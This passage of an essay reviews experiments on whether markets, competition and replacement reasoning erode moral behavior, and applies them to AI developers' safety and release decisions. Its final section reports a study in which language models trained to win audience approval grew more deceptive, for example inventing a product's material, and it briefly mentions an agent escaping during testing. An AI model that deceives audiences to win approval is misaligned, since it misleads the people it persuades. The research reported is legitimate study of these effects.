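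The law professor Holly Doremus wrote in Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) that the phrase "markets erode morals" implied a lasting change that the experiment could not show. According to The Local, Falk told a newspaper that people in markets "break their own moral standards", which supports a narrower reading. People can break their own standards only if they still hold them, so Falk's description is of people failing to follow their norms, not of the norms eroding.

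### Why prices fell

Falk and Szech saw the falling prices in the larger market as another sign of moral decay. A trader who watches others sell a mouse's life for little money may come to think that a low price is acceptable. But the larger market also had two more sellers than buyers, which tends to lower prices whatever is being traded.

Sutter, Huber and colleagues (2019), in *Where to look for the morals in markets?*, separated the two explanations. In Innsbruck, 640 students traded in groups of ten for ten periods, with each buyer and seller bargaining over 21.40 euros. In half of the markets, each trade canceled a donation to UNICEF that would have vaccinated 50 children against measles. Trades in the other markets had no such consequence. The researchers also varied the ratio of sellers to buyers, which was six to four, four to six or five to five.

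With more sellers than buyers, prices fell by about 0.50 euros per period even when trading harmed nobody. They fell only about half as fast when trading canceled vaccinations. With more buyers than sellers, prices rose in both kinds of market. We should therefore expect prices to fall in a market with nine sellers and seven buyers, whether or not the traders care about harming mice.

The coupon control seems to conflict with this, because *Markets Tempt* reports that coupon prices did not fall as mouse prices did. This may be because a coupon is worth something to its owner, who has no reason to sell it for less. Sellers of mice, like the sellers in Innsbruck, gave up nothing of their own by trading, so only their conscience kept them from cutting the price.

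Participants' morals affected how much they traded. In the harmless markets, they made at least 97 percent of all possible trades. When a trade canceled a donation, they made 67 percent with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, and up to 93 percent with unequal numbers. About 16 percent of participants in the harmful markets traded no more than twice in ten periods, compared with 2 percent in the harmless ones.

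On the side of the market with fewer people, each person who never traded prevented about one trade per period. Refusing to trade on the more crowded side prevented almost no trades, because someone else traded instead.

Trading in the harmful markets did not increase over the ten periods, and if anything it declined slightly. If people were becoming used to the harm, we would expect it to increase, especially since price changes made trading increasingly profitable for the side with fewer people.

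### One decision or ten

Bartling and colleagues tested the effect of repetition directly. Their participants faced the choice described earlier, between up to 20 francs for themselves and a 60-franc donation for leprosy surgery. The researchers ran four versions of the experiment, with or without a market and with one period or ten.

In the market versions, two people had three minutes to agree on how to split 20 francs. In the non-market versions, one person went through all 21 ways of splitting the same sum with a passive partner and accepted or rejected each. The sum, the number of people affected and the possible splits were the same in both settings. The researchers also removed a difference in timing. Falk and Szech's traders had a practice auction after watching the video, which gave any emotional effect time to fade, while people deciding alone chose immediately. In the new experiment,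 participants heard about the donation only after the practice round.

Of the 666 participants, 404 made decisions in one of the four versions. Another 200 were passive partners, and 62 rated the social norm. The table shows the percentage of decision-makers who accepted 10 francs or less.

| | One period | Ten periods, by lowest price | Ten periods, by median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No market | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |
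| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

Comparing a single decision without a market (41.2 percent) to ten periods with a market (74.5 percent) closely reproduces the mouse result, even though the harm and the country were different. But the original experiment did not include a single period with a market or ten periods without one, and adding them changes what the result means. The market made almost no difference with one period, and its effect over ten periods was small enough to be chance. The number of periods made a clear difference both with and without a market.

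Reservation prices are harder to measure in a market. Someone who accepts an offer of 12 francs might have settled for 8, but the researchers see only the 12, so traders can look more principled than they are. Bartling and colleagues therefore also counted everyone who accepted any amount up to the full 20 francs. With one period, 61.8 percent did so without a market and 56.1 percent in a market. With ten periods, the shares were 78.6 percent without a market and 84.9 percent in a market by lowest price, and 72.4 and 74.5 percent by median price. None of these differences was statistically significant.

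This experiment could still have missed a small market effect. With about 100 decision-makers in each version, the one-period comparison has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to rule out a gap as large as the 26 points in the mouse experiment, but detecting a difference of a few points takes a much larger study, such as the one by Huber and colleagues with its 45 designs. This experiment also did not test what happens when several sellers compete for too few buyers, as in the larger mouse market.

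Bartling and colleagues write that neither their data nor the mouse data support the claim that markets erode moral values, but they caution that they have not shown markets in general to be harmless. They kept their main conclusion when the study appeared in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2023. Falk and Szech answered the earlier challenge from Breyer and Weimann, but they do not seem to have published a reply to Bartling and colleagues.

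### How much of the rise comes from the measure

To make their results comparable with the mouse experiment, Bartling and colleagues first classified people by the lowest price they accepted in any of the ten periods. Someone who refuses 10 francs nine times and accepts it once then counts the same as someone who accepts it every time. More periods give people more chances to accept a low price at least once, so the share counted as accepting it rises even if nobody's morals have changed.

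Suppose 41 percent of people always accept 10 francs, and everyone else has a 5 percent chance of accepting in each period. In any one period, about 44 percent accept. Over ten periods, 40 percent of the others will accept at least once (1 − 0.95^10), so the share under the lowest-price measure would be about 65 percent, close to the 69.4 percent in the table.

The median price, the middle of a person's ten prices, is less sensitive to a single lapse. Using it cuts the rise roughly in half, to 16 percentage points without a market and 15 with one. The remaining rise is less certain. The researchers' one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, gave p-values of 0.017 and 0.024. A test for change in either direction would roughly double those values, leaving them just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

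The share of people accepting 10 francs also stayed roughly level from one period to the next, so "erosion" is misleading because it suggests that people gradually got worse. They seem to have behaved differently in the ten-period version from early on, when they had made few choices but knew that more were coming.

### Moral licensing

Bartling and colleagues suggest *moral licensing* as an explanation. A person who has just done the right thing may feel entitled to a lapse. Someone can also take the money now while planning to be good later, or make up for a lapse by doing good afterwards, which psychologists call moral cleansing.

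They looked for this pattern among the 98 people who decided ten times without a market. Forty-one named the same price in every period, and 41.5 percent of them accepted 10 francs or less, almost exactly the share among people who decided only once. Of the 57 who changed their price at least once, 89.5 percent accepted 10 francs or less when judged by their lowest price, but only 42.1 percent did when judged by their highest, which reflects their most moral choice.

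When people choose repeatedly, their most moral choices look like the one-period results. This fits the idea that people have a standard, meet it at least once and relax it at other times. Random variation around the standard they would apply to a single choice would not, by itself, explain the pattern as well, because then their median prices should look like the one-period results.

The evidence for licensing is indirect. Comparing a person's highest and lowest prices does not show whether the lapses came after the good choices, as the simplest version of licensing predicts. Payment also differed between the versions, since each period in the ten-period versions had only a one-in-ten chance of counting. The mouse price list suggests this did not matter much, but Bartling and colleagues did not test the effect of payment separately. They describe their analysis of repetition as inconclusive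 because they designed the experiment to check the mouse result.

### Firms that face the same decision again

Each time developers finish a model, they decide whether it is ready to release. If the licensing explanation is right, managers who delayed one release for extra testing may feel freer to hurry the next. They may also skip a test now because they intend to run it next time. Both could happen at a company with no rivals, since the rise in the experiment was just as large among people who had nobody to bargain with. Competition might still contribute by making companies release models more often.

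This kind of *repeated choice* differs from the *repeated dealing* in the race models, where a rival can respond. In the experiment by Bartling and colleagues, a computer paired traders with new partners at random in each period, and the passive partners in the other versions could not act, so conduct brought neither cooperation nor retaliation later. AI developers face both situations at once, because a series of releases gives managers more occasions to excuse a lapse and rivals more chances to notice and respond.

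The effect is unlikely to be the same size among AI developers. The students made their ten choices within an hour and a half, and only one of those choices counted. An AI company may have months between releases, several people have to agree to each one, and every release has consequences.

For very serious harms, however, the lowest-price measure may be more informative than the median. It exaggerates how much people's morals change, but a single careless release can cause a disaster. A developer that skips an essential test 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of skipping it at least once in ten releases, even if its standards never decline.

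One response is to set the conditions for release in advance and apply them to every model, as many safety frameworks try to do. Managers then have less room to use a past delay to justify a laxer decision next time. In the experiment, the people who named the same price every time behaved like those who chose only once. But they chose to be consistent, and nobody tested whether a rule would have made the others consistent too. A consistent standard can also be low, since 17 of the 41 people who never changed their price accepted 10 francs or less every time.

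## How large the average effect is, and how much it depends on the experiment

Huber and colleagues pooled experiments by 45 teams on one question, "Does competition affect moral behavior?" Together, the experiments are large enough to detect an effect that one alone could miss, and comparing them shows how much the answer depends on the design.

### Forty-five experiments on one question

Ninety-five teams submitted a design, and the organizers drew 50 at random. Four of those teams never delivered their software and one design could not run on the recruitment platform, which left 45. In January 2022, 18,123 people completed one of the experiments online, about 400 per design. Each experiment randomly assigned participants to a condition with competition or one without.

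Every team registered its measure of moral behavior and its analysis before anyone took part, so no team could choose a more flattering measure afterwards or quietly drop an experiment that found nothing. *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research* (Bartoš, 2024) criticizes the field's published record for its poor quality, which makes these safeguards important. The project's rules, on its website #ManyDesigns, also banned deception and any physical or psychological harm to participants, so the moral choices were mild.

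In one design, participants had five minutes to solve matrix puzzles. They reported their own scores and earned 10 pence for each answer they said was correct. Those in the competitive condition earned another 70 pence if they reported a higher score than a randomly chosen rival. The researchers measured how much people overstated their scores.

In another design, participants first did a dull task, moving sliders to their midpoints. In the competitive condition, whoever completed the most in a group of 25 won £10, while the control group had no such prize. Everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. A third team offered only symbolic medals for winning, then let people pay a little to raise or lower the earnings of others in their group.

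These experiments test different things. In the puzzle contest, lying helps a person win a bonus worth as much as seven invented answers, so competition adds a financial reason to cheat. In the slider contest, the moral choice comes after the contest and cannot affect who wins, so competition can only change donations indirectly, for instance through people's mood or their sense of what they have earned. An AI developer that skips a test to release a model sooner is more like the puzzle contestant.

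### The average

To combine such different measures, Huber and colleagues converted each result into an *effect size*, d, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A negative d means people behaved worse under competition. Across the 45 designs, the average d was −0.086, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.144 to −0.027.

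That figure comes from applying one standard analysis to every experiment. The teams' own analyses gave almost the same average, −0.085. The organizers had decided in advance to call a result statistically significant only if its p-value was below 0.005, and "suggestive" if it was between 0.005 and 0.05. The average was significant in the standard analysis (p = 0.004) but only suggestive in the teams' own analyses (p = 0.008).

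Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small, so this effect is very small. If behavior follows a normal distribution, a randomly chosen competitor behaves worse than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if competition had no effect. If half of the control group cheated, about 54 percent of the competitors would. The 26-point gap in the mouse experiment is a d of roughly −0.5, about six times the average effect.

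### The variation between designs

Behavior was clearly worse under competition in seven of the 45 designs (p < 0.05), clearly better in two, and not clearly different in 36. Some of this spread comes from the limited number of participants in each experiment. The rest is *design heterogeneity*, meaning that different reasonable experiments on the same question have different true effects (the results they would give with unlimited participants).

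Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If these effects are normally distributed, people would behave better under competition in roughly three in ten reasonable designs. About a quarter of designs would have a negative effect of at least 0.2, and fewer than one in twenty would have a positive effect that large. Replication Index's *Mindful Meta-Analysis* (2025) recommends looking at shares like these, because many experiments can have sizable effects even when the average is near zero.

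These shares are rough. If the effects were normally distributed with this spread, we would expect about twelve clearly negative results and three clearly positive ones, but the teams found seven and two. A few designs with unusually large effects may account for much of the variation.

A researcher who picked one of the 45 designs at random and ran it once could expect a result between −0.477 and 0.308. With unlimited participants, the range would still be −0.415 to 0.246, so recruiting more people for one experiment does little to answer the general question. If every design had the same true effect, a single experiment with about 4,200 people would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.086 at the usual 5 percent threshold. With the variation that Huber and colleagues found, reaching the same chance takes more than 40 designs with 400 people each.

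Results on other questions about human behavior also depend on the design of the experiment, often more heavily. In *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (2020), fifteen teams designed studies of five questions about moral judgment, negotiation and unconscious attitudes. For four of the five, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. In *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (2024), Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues compared these results with those on competition by measuring how much a study's margin of error must grow to allow for the choice of design. It must be multiplied by 1.92 for competition and morality, the smallest of eleven estimates, whose median is 3.36.

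Holzmeister and colleagues also calculate how much this variation between designs weakens the evidence from a single experiment. Suppose a hypothesis has a 30 percent chance of being true, and a well-powered experiment then finds a statistically significant effect. That chance rises to 88.5 percent if the choice of design makes no difference, but only to 49.2 percent if it doubles the margin of error, which is close to the figure for competition. A striking result from one experiment, in either direction, should therefore change our opinion much less than its p-value suggests.

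### What did not explain the variation

To test whether poor experiments caused the disagreement, each team rated ten other designs, before seeing any results, for how informative they would be. The ratings explained almost none of the variation. However, Huber and colleagues found an average effect of −0.132 in the worse-rated half of the designs and −0.043 in the better-rated half. The smaller effect could easily be due to chance (p = 0.159). This difference is a reason to trust the overall average less. But the better-rated half is also compatible with any effect between about −0.10 and 0.02, which includes the overall average, and the gap between the halves could also be due to chance.

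The organizers also sorted the designs by what they measured and how people competed. They had not planned this comparison in advance.

| Type of design | Designs | Average d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating or deception | 23 | −0.132 | −0.216 to −0.049 |
| Donations to charity | 9 | −0.005 | −0.133 to 0.123 |
| Generosity to other participants | 9 | 0.031 | −0.114 to 0.176 |
| Other moral behavior | 4 | −0.246 | −0.446 to −0.046 |
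| Winning affected pay | 35 | −0.064 | −0.131 to 0.002 |
| Winning did not affect pay | 10 | −0.163 | −0.305 to −0.022 |

Competition seems to have made people more dishonest without making them less generous. But the evidence for a difference between types of moral behavior is weak (p = 0.044 with the standard analysis and 0.076 with the teams' own analyses). If the pattern is real, it matters for AI developers, whose safety norms call for both honesty and generosity. Exaggerating how well a model did in testing is dishonest, while spending money to protect outsiders is closer to giving to charity, where the experiments found no sign of an effect.

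The average effect of competition was nearly the same in the 26 designs where bad behavior helped people win, as in the puzzle contest, and the 19 where it did not, although we might expect competition to do more harm in the first group. Together, the type of moral behavior, whether there was prize money and whether misconduct helped people win explained only 6.4 percent of the design heterogeneity. Some groups contained so few designs that the study could have missed real differences.

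Dropout may have distorted a few of the results. If honest participants leave the competitive condition more often than dishonest ones, those who remain will be less honest on average even though nobody's behavior has changed. Overall, about 8 percent of participants dropped out of each condition, but in four designs the rates differed noticeably between the two conditions. Those four designs had an average effect of about −0.33. Without them, the overall average shrinks to −0.066 (p = 0.029), so uneven dropout could account for up to a quarter of an already small effect.

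### Is an average the right thing to calculate?

In *Meaningless Means #3*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) argue that averages of this kind often mean little because they include invalid tests and combine results that aren't comparable. Their example is a summary of earlier research on dishonesty, in which even experiments built around a private coin flip differ greatly. An earlier post directs the criticism mainly at summaries of studies with different manipulations or outcomes, and the 45 designs fit that description well.

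Huber and colleagues avoided some of the usual faults by including every experiment that ran, whatever it found, and having the designs rated beforehand. But the average still depends on which experiments researchers proposed. About half of the teams chose to measure cheating. If they had all measured donations or generosity instead, the average would probably have been close to zero. The figure of −0.086 is best read as the typical result of the experiments that economists and psychologists think of when asked this question, not as the effect of competition everywhere.

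Researchers can learn more about why results differ by deliberately varying an experiment's features. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, did this with a game in which players pay into a shared fund and can sometimes pay to fine one another. They varied 14 features across 360 conditions, with 7,100 participants. Allowing fines lowered a group's earnings by as much as 44 percent in some conditions and raised them by as much as 43 percent in others. The best predictor of the result was whether players could talk to each other. The researchers' models then predicted the results of new experiments better than human experts did.

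Letting teams choose their own designs seems to reveal less about why results vary than changing the designs systematically. In *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms*, König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues (2026) tested methods that 129 teams submitted for combining people's forecasts. Almost no feature of the methods or the teams consistently explained which methods did well. An experiment like that of Alsobay and colleagues, but on competition and moral behavior, could vary the number of rivals, the size of the prize and the chance of being caught. All three differ between an online contest and the AI industry.

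### From online participants to AI companies

The participants competed for at most 15 minutes, for an average bonus of no more than £1.70, against strangers they would never meet again. Huber and colleagues warn that people may care more about the outcome when they know their opponent. *Psychological constraint on unethical behavior in team-based competition* suggests that a contest resembling past rivalries can provoke unethical behavior. AI companies face the same few rivals with each release, so the effect could be stronger among them than it was in the online experiments.

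The comparison with no competition at all is also artificial, because every major AI developer already has rivals. The practical question is how behavior changes as competition becomes more or less intense. Unethical behavior may not rise steadily with competition. *Psychological constraint* cites an experiment in which a medium level of competition produced the most unethical behavior. If that pattern holds more widely, intensifying already fierce competition could do less damage than its first stages did, but the 45 designs were not built to show this.

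Companies also make decisions differently from individuals. A board or a safety team can stop a release that one impatient manager would have approved, but shared responsibility can also make a bad decision easier, as Falk and Szech reported for groups deciding about mice. Executives may also differ from the people in the experiments. Holzmeister and colleagues found that results usually vary little between groups of participants, but most of those groups were students in Western countries. Executives have reached their positions through years of competition, and their companies have survived it. Random assignment removes this selection by design, so the experiments cannot measure its effect.

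Even a small average effect could matter if other firms match the least careful one. Suppose that without competition, developers' care is normally distributed, and that a developer is dangerous only if its care is more than two standard deviations below that distribution's average. About 2.3 percent of developers would then be dangerous. If competition lowers every developer's care by 0.086 standard deviations, the share rises to 2.8 percent, an increase of more than a fifth. In an industry of five developers, the chance that at least one is dangerous rises from 10.9 to 13.2 percent.

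The choice of design matters more than the average in this example. If competition between AI developers resembles the experiments at the harmful end of the range, with a true effect of −0.415, the chance is 25 percent. At the other end, with a true effect of 0.246, it is 6 percent, which is lower than without competition. The number of firms also matters. The least careful of five randomly chosen firms would on average be 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the least careful of six would be 1.27 below. Adding a sixth firm therefore lowers the industry's weakest standard slightly more than the average effect of competition does, even if no firm changes its behavior.

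The experiments could also overstate the effect on large AI companies. Participants were anonymous, and someone who exaggerated a puzzle score had no reputation to lose and no colleague who might report it. A developer that lies about a safety test risks exposure by its staff, lawsuits, and the loss of customers who relied on the result. These risks restrain a company only when someone is likely to find out, so the small online effect may be a better guide to what developers do in private, such as cutting short an internal test they never promised to publish.

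## If I don't, someone else will: replacement and selection of the least careful

The average effect across 45 experiments is small, but one feature of competition could still matter a great deal. One such feature may be whether refusing to do harm prevents that harm. In the larger mouse market, for example, a seller's refusal might not save the mouse.

### Two mechanisms

Suppose a product harms outsiders, and each firm independently has a 10 percent chance of being willing to sell it. If only one firm can make the product, it reaches the market 10 percent of the time. If five firms can make it, and any of them could serve every customer, it reaches the market 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^5). The firms' morals are the same in both cases, but with five firms the least scrupulous one determines whether the product is sold, an effect called *market selection*.

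*Replacement reasoning* can lead a firm that objects to the harm to sell the product anyway, because it expects a rival to step in. Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for his part in hiding the energy company Enron's losses, said that if he had refused, the company would have found another finance chief. He added that this did not excuse him. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes him as an example of someone who believed he was not *pivotal*, meaning that his refusal would not have reduced the total harm. The argument works only on people who judge actions by their consequences, not on those who think it is wrong to take part whatever others do.

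Restraining the least careful firm should help if the problem is that competition selects for such firms. But if firms take on business they dislike because they expect someone else to do it otherwise, another firm will take over the restrained firm's business, perhaps one that had disliked that business until then. The two mechanisms are hard to tell apart in real industries because both depend on firms being able to take over each other's business.

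### Ten traders and a vaccine donation

In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) designed an experiment to separate them. Five buyers and five sellers traded one unit at a time, and each trade canceled a donation of 1.50 euros to UNICEF, enough for four doses of measles vaccine. The gain a buyer and seller could share shrank as trading went on. In the smallest market, it was 3.80 euros for the first unit, then 2.40, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20. All buyers valued a given unit equally and all sellers had the same costs, so nobody had a stronger financial reason to trade than anyone else on their side.

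The three main versions, each with 100 participants, differed in how much one person could trade. In SINGLE, each person could trade one unit. In MULTI, the market was three times as large and each person could trade three. FULL had the same 15 units and the same gains as MULTI, but any buyer or seller could trade all of them.

| Version | Limit per trader | Units available | Average units traded | Share of available units | Traders who tried to trade for a 0.20-euro gain |
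|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINGLE | 1 | 5 | 3.8 | 75.5% | 16% |
| MULTI | 3 | 15 | 11.7 | 78.3% | 32% |
| FULL | 15 | 15 | 14.9 | 99% | 83% |

In SINGLE and MULTI, a trader who refuses takes a fifth of the market's capacity out of use, so every trader is pivotal. In FULL, no trader is pivotal, and trade reached practically the level we would expect from people who cared nothing about the donations. Trading the last three units canceled 4.50 euros of donations and gave the traders 0.60 euros to share.

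The same people cared about the vaccines when they decided alone. Across the study, participants wanted an average of 1.42 euros to cancel a 1.50-euro donation. Only 9 percent of those in FULL would cancel a first donation for 0.20 euros when they decided alone.

The last column of the table exaggerates the difference in attitudes. When the final unit comes up in SINGLE, four buyers and four sellers have already used their allowance, so only two people can still trade, compared with all ten in FULL. Comparing the amounts traded has a similar problem, because SINGLE reaches its maximum only if all ten people are willing to trade, whereas one willing buyer and one willing seller could complete every trade in FULL. A few unscrupulous traders could therefore have produced the result without anyone else changing their behavior.

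### Was it selection or replacement?

Most of the traders who were more reluctant to cancel donations still tried to trade, so the trading was not confined to a few unscrupulous people. Ziegler and colleagues split the traders in FULL by how much money they had wanted for canceling donations when deciding alone. In the half who wanted less, 94 percent tried to trade the least profitable units, compared with 72 percent in the half who wanted more.

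In a follow-up, the researchers formed eight groups from people whose concern for the donations was close to average, and told the members this. Eight other groups combined people who cared very little with people who cared a lot. Under the rules of FULL, the similar groups traded 99.8 percent of the units and the mixed groups traded all of them. Trade can therefore reach the selfish level even when no trader is unusually selfish.

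This does not show that selection is weak in general, because trade was already so close to its maximum that selection could add almost nothing. The experiment also did not test selection among people who could not tell themselves that someone else would trade. Participants demanded less money per donation as the number of donations rose, which gives an unscrupulous trader an advantage that grows with each trade. Selection might matter more in an industry where scrupulous firms ignore the replacement argument.

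Ziegler and colleagues then tested replacement reasoning by changing what people expected of others. Just before the thirteenth of 15 units, they showed some participants results from an earlier session in which an average of 8.5 traders had been active at that point, and showed others results from a session in which nobody had been. Those who saw the busy session expected 7.3 other people to try to trade, while those who saw the quiet one expected 3.6. Among those who had to make the first offers, 70 percent tried to trade after seeing the busy session and 44 percent after seeing the quiet one.

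Expectations about others clearly affected behavior, but replacement reasoning is not the only possible cause. Someone who learns that almost everyone traded may conclude that trading is acceptable, or may be willing to follow a norm only if others do. The researchers also asked some traders how likely it was that the next trade depended on them, which is the belief that replacement reasoning requires. Their answers were unrelated to how many others they expected to be active. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that the question was too difficult. The comparison between MULTI and FULL is better evidence for replacement reasoning, because the two differed in whether people could be replaced, and neither gave them information about how others behave.

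They conclude that a cap on each trader keeps everyone pivotal, as in MULTI, but a shared quota with tradable permits does not, because somebody else can buy the permit that a scrupulous firm declines. They also doubt that closing Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, will end the American opioid crisis if other suppliers can replace it.

### The traders still thought it was wrong

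At the end of the experiment, participants rated how socially appropriate it was to cancel a donation for 1 euro. As in the leprosy experiment, they earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, so the ratings measure what people believed others would approve of. Of 1,022 participants, 841 (82 percent) rated canceling inappropriate when a person decided alone. Participants judged the same act in a market a little less harshly, but on average still rated it "somewhat socially inappropriate."

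The ratings did not differ detectably between MULTI and FULL, although people in FULL traded far more. The extra trade in FULL therefore came from people breaking the norm. Markets in general may also have eroded the norm slightly, since people judged a market trade more leniently than the same choice made alone. One participant wrote afterwards that the selfishness they saw had almost made them cry.

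Some effects of trading lasted beyond the market. When participants later decided alone again, those who had been in MULTI or FULL wanted about 20 cents less to cancel a donation than they had before trading. Replacement reasoning cannot explain this, because the drop was about as large in MULTI, where everyone was pivotal, as in FULL. People in the multi-unit markets also came to underestimate how much their peers cared about the donations. An AI executive who watches rivals hurry their releases could make the same mistake and conclude that they do not care about safety, when they are only reacting to one another.

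Ziegler and colleagues also found a market effect in SINGLE, which leaves little room for replacement reasoning. Over four periods, 89 percent of traders canceled a donation for 1.50 euros or less at least once, compared with 59 percent of people who made the same number of decisions alone. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir had found almost no such gap in their leprosy experiment. The results may differ because people who decided alone in the leprosy experiment also got money for a passive partner by accepting, which gave them a generous reason to accept. In a working paper, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2020) argue that a plain choice between personal gain and harm to others is more familiar, and so better suited to studying norms.

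### Groups of eight

Falk and colleagues studied the same excuse without a market. They put people in groups of eight and assigned eight mice to each group. Everyone chose privately between 10 euros and nothing, and if even one person took the money, all eight mice died. In these groups, 58.6 percent of people took the money, compared with 46.0 percent of people who each decided the fate of one mouse.

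Every mouse in the groups died, but replacement reasoning accounts for almost none of the extra deaths. If people in groups had chosen exactly as people deciding alone did, at least one person would still have taken the money in 99.3 percent of groups (1 − 0.54^8). The extra deaths came from the rule that one person is enough, and market selection works in the same way. Replacement reasoning explains the rise of about 13 percentage points in the share of people who took the money.

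In Falk and colleagues' model, a person believes that refusing the money has a probability p of saving the mice. Taking it is worthwhile if the moral cost of the deaths is no more than the payment divided by p. Someone who would need 40 euros to cause the deaths alone should therefore take 10 euros once p falls to 25 percent. Each person who gives in also lowers p for the others, so believing that refusing is pointless can make it so.

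A second experiment replaced the mice with donations for children with cancer. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7 percent took 10 euros instead of giving 15 to the charity. In groups of eight, where one person could cancel the whole group's donation, 58.3 percent took the money. That share rose to 70.8 percent when the groups learned the outcome and chose again, but the share barely changed when people deciding alone repeated the choice. Most people in the groups had greatly overestimated the chance that their own choice would decide the outcome. They lowered their estimates after the first round, but these were still far too high.

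In another version, the eight people chose in turn and could see whether anyone had already canceled the donation. In the first round, about 32 percent took the money while the donation was intact, and about 95 percent did after it had been canceled. Only two of the 30 donations survived. But when group members chose at the same time, about 18 percent of those who were certain that refusing would change nothing refused anyway, in both the mouse and the charity experiments.

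### Can a clear norm block the excuse?

A third set of experiments suggests that a social norm can limit the replacement excuse. In a working paper, Bartling and Özdemir (2017) reported that people did not use the excuse when a norm classified the selfish action as immoral. Without such a norm, people were more inclined to act selfishly if another participant could do so in their place. In the published version, *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) are more cautious, saying that their data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse.

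This seems to conflict with FULL, where most people recognized a norm and broke it. One explanation is that the norm was not clear enough. Raters in the leprosy experiment agreed almost unanimously, while 82 percent agreed in the vaccine study. Those 82 percent were also judging a choice made alone, and participants judged market trades more leniently. A norm with almost no dissenters might have held in FULL. But the mouse experiment counts somewhat against this explanation, because gassing a healthy animal for money is not trivial and the excuse still worked. Falk and colleagues did not measure the norm, so we can't be sure how clear it was.

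Watching others may also matter. Traders in FULL saw units change hands over four periods, and each trade was evidence that people were ignoring the norm. In the charity experiment, selfish choices rose after people learned what their group had done. But people in groups were already more selfish in the first round, before they had seen what others did, so watching others can be only part of the explanation.

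The number of possible replacements could reconcile the results more fully. A norm restrains a person directly, but it also makes others less likely to step in, which makes the excuse less true. Suppose each potential replacement has an independent 80 percent chance of obeying the norm. A refusal then prevents the harm 80 percent of the time with one potential replacement, 41 percent with four (as on each side of the market in FULL), and 21 percent with seven (as in the groups of eight). The same norm could therefore make the excuse mostly false in a small group but leave it mostly true in a larger one. Researchers could test this by varying the number of replacements and the clarity of the norm in the same experiment. If this explanation is correct, a safety norm is more likely to work when only two or three developers can build the most capable models.

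### When competition leaves ethics intact

In these experiments, people could only take part in the harm or refuse. A firm can often sell a more careful version of the product instead. Dewatripont and Tirole show that under certain conditions, how much care such a firm takes does not depend on how much competition it faces.

Suppose a safeguard costs a firm 1 euro per customer and makes the product 2 euros less attractive to each of them. The firm values the harm it prevents at 4 euros per customer. It can add the safeguard and cut its price by 2 euros, so that customers are as satisfied as before and none of them leave. The firm gives up 3 euros per customer and gains something it values at 4. This is worthwhile whether it has two rivals or twenty. In general, the firm keeps adding care until

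αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a).

Here a is the level of care, W′ is the social benefit of a little more care per unit sold, and α is the weight that the firm gives to that benefit. The extra production cost is c′, and φ′ is the price cut that keeps customers satisfied. No term depends on the number of rivals. Under stronger competition, a firm that becomes more careful without cutting its price loses more customers but less profit on each one, and the two effects cancel out. The result also holds for a firm that worries about harm done by its rivals, because the price cut leaves their sales unchanged.

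The result depends on three assumptions: the firm's moral concern is proportional to how much it sells, prices can adjust freely, and the cost of care is also proportional to sales. If a regulator fixes the price, a firm cannot compensate customers for extra care. More competition then lowers standards where customers prefer a careless supplier and raises them where customers prefer a careful one. A very ethical firm may also be unable to cut its price without making a loss, in which case it has to move towards the standards of less ethical rivals. Dewatripont and Tirole would rather protect very ethical firms than weaken competition policy.

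AI developers do not fit the assumption about costs well. A developer tests a model once, however many people use it. A test that costs 10 million euros adds 1 euro per customer for a developer with 10 million customers, but 2.50 euros for one with 4 million. If harm grows with the number of customers, a developer that loses market share has less reason to run the test. Some harms, such as an agent escaping during internal testing, do not grow with sales. A smaller developer then has just as much harm to prevent but less revenue to pay for preventing it.

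Customers also have to know how careful each firm is. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, change the model so that customers see only the industry's average conduct. If customers value care, a firm that improves its conduct raises the whole industry's reputation but receives only a fraction of the reward, a fifth if there are five firms, so adding firms lowers standards. If customers prefer leniency, adding firms raises standards, because a careless firm gains less from its own carelessness. Ponthière and Stevens, in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, likewise argue that markets transmit moral values imperfectly and so produce too little moral conduct.

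Dewatripont and Tirole's model and the vaccine experiment are compatible because they concern different decisions. Their model applies to a developer that can make an AI model safer and charge a little less for it. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous AI model at all is closer to a trader in FULL.

### Selection without anyone reasoning

Selection can also lower standards inside a product, without anyone needing an excuse. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. Each model wrote competing sales pitches for the same product, and 20 simulated customers, played by another language model, chose between them. The researchers trained the model on the winning pitch and discarded the loser. They did the same with election statements and with social media posts about news stories.

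The table shows results for a method that also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. The gain is a trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. Another language model judged whether messages misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| Setting | Model | Gain in win rate | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
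| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. In the sixth case, Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation, so gaining popularity does not always require more deception.

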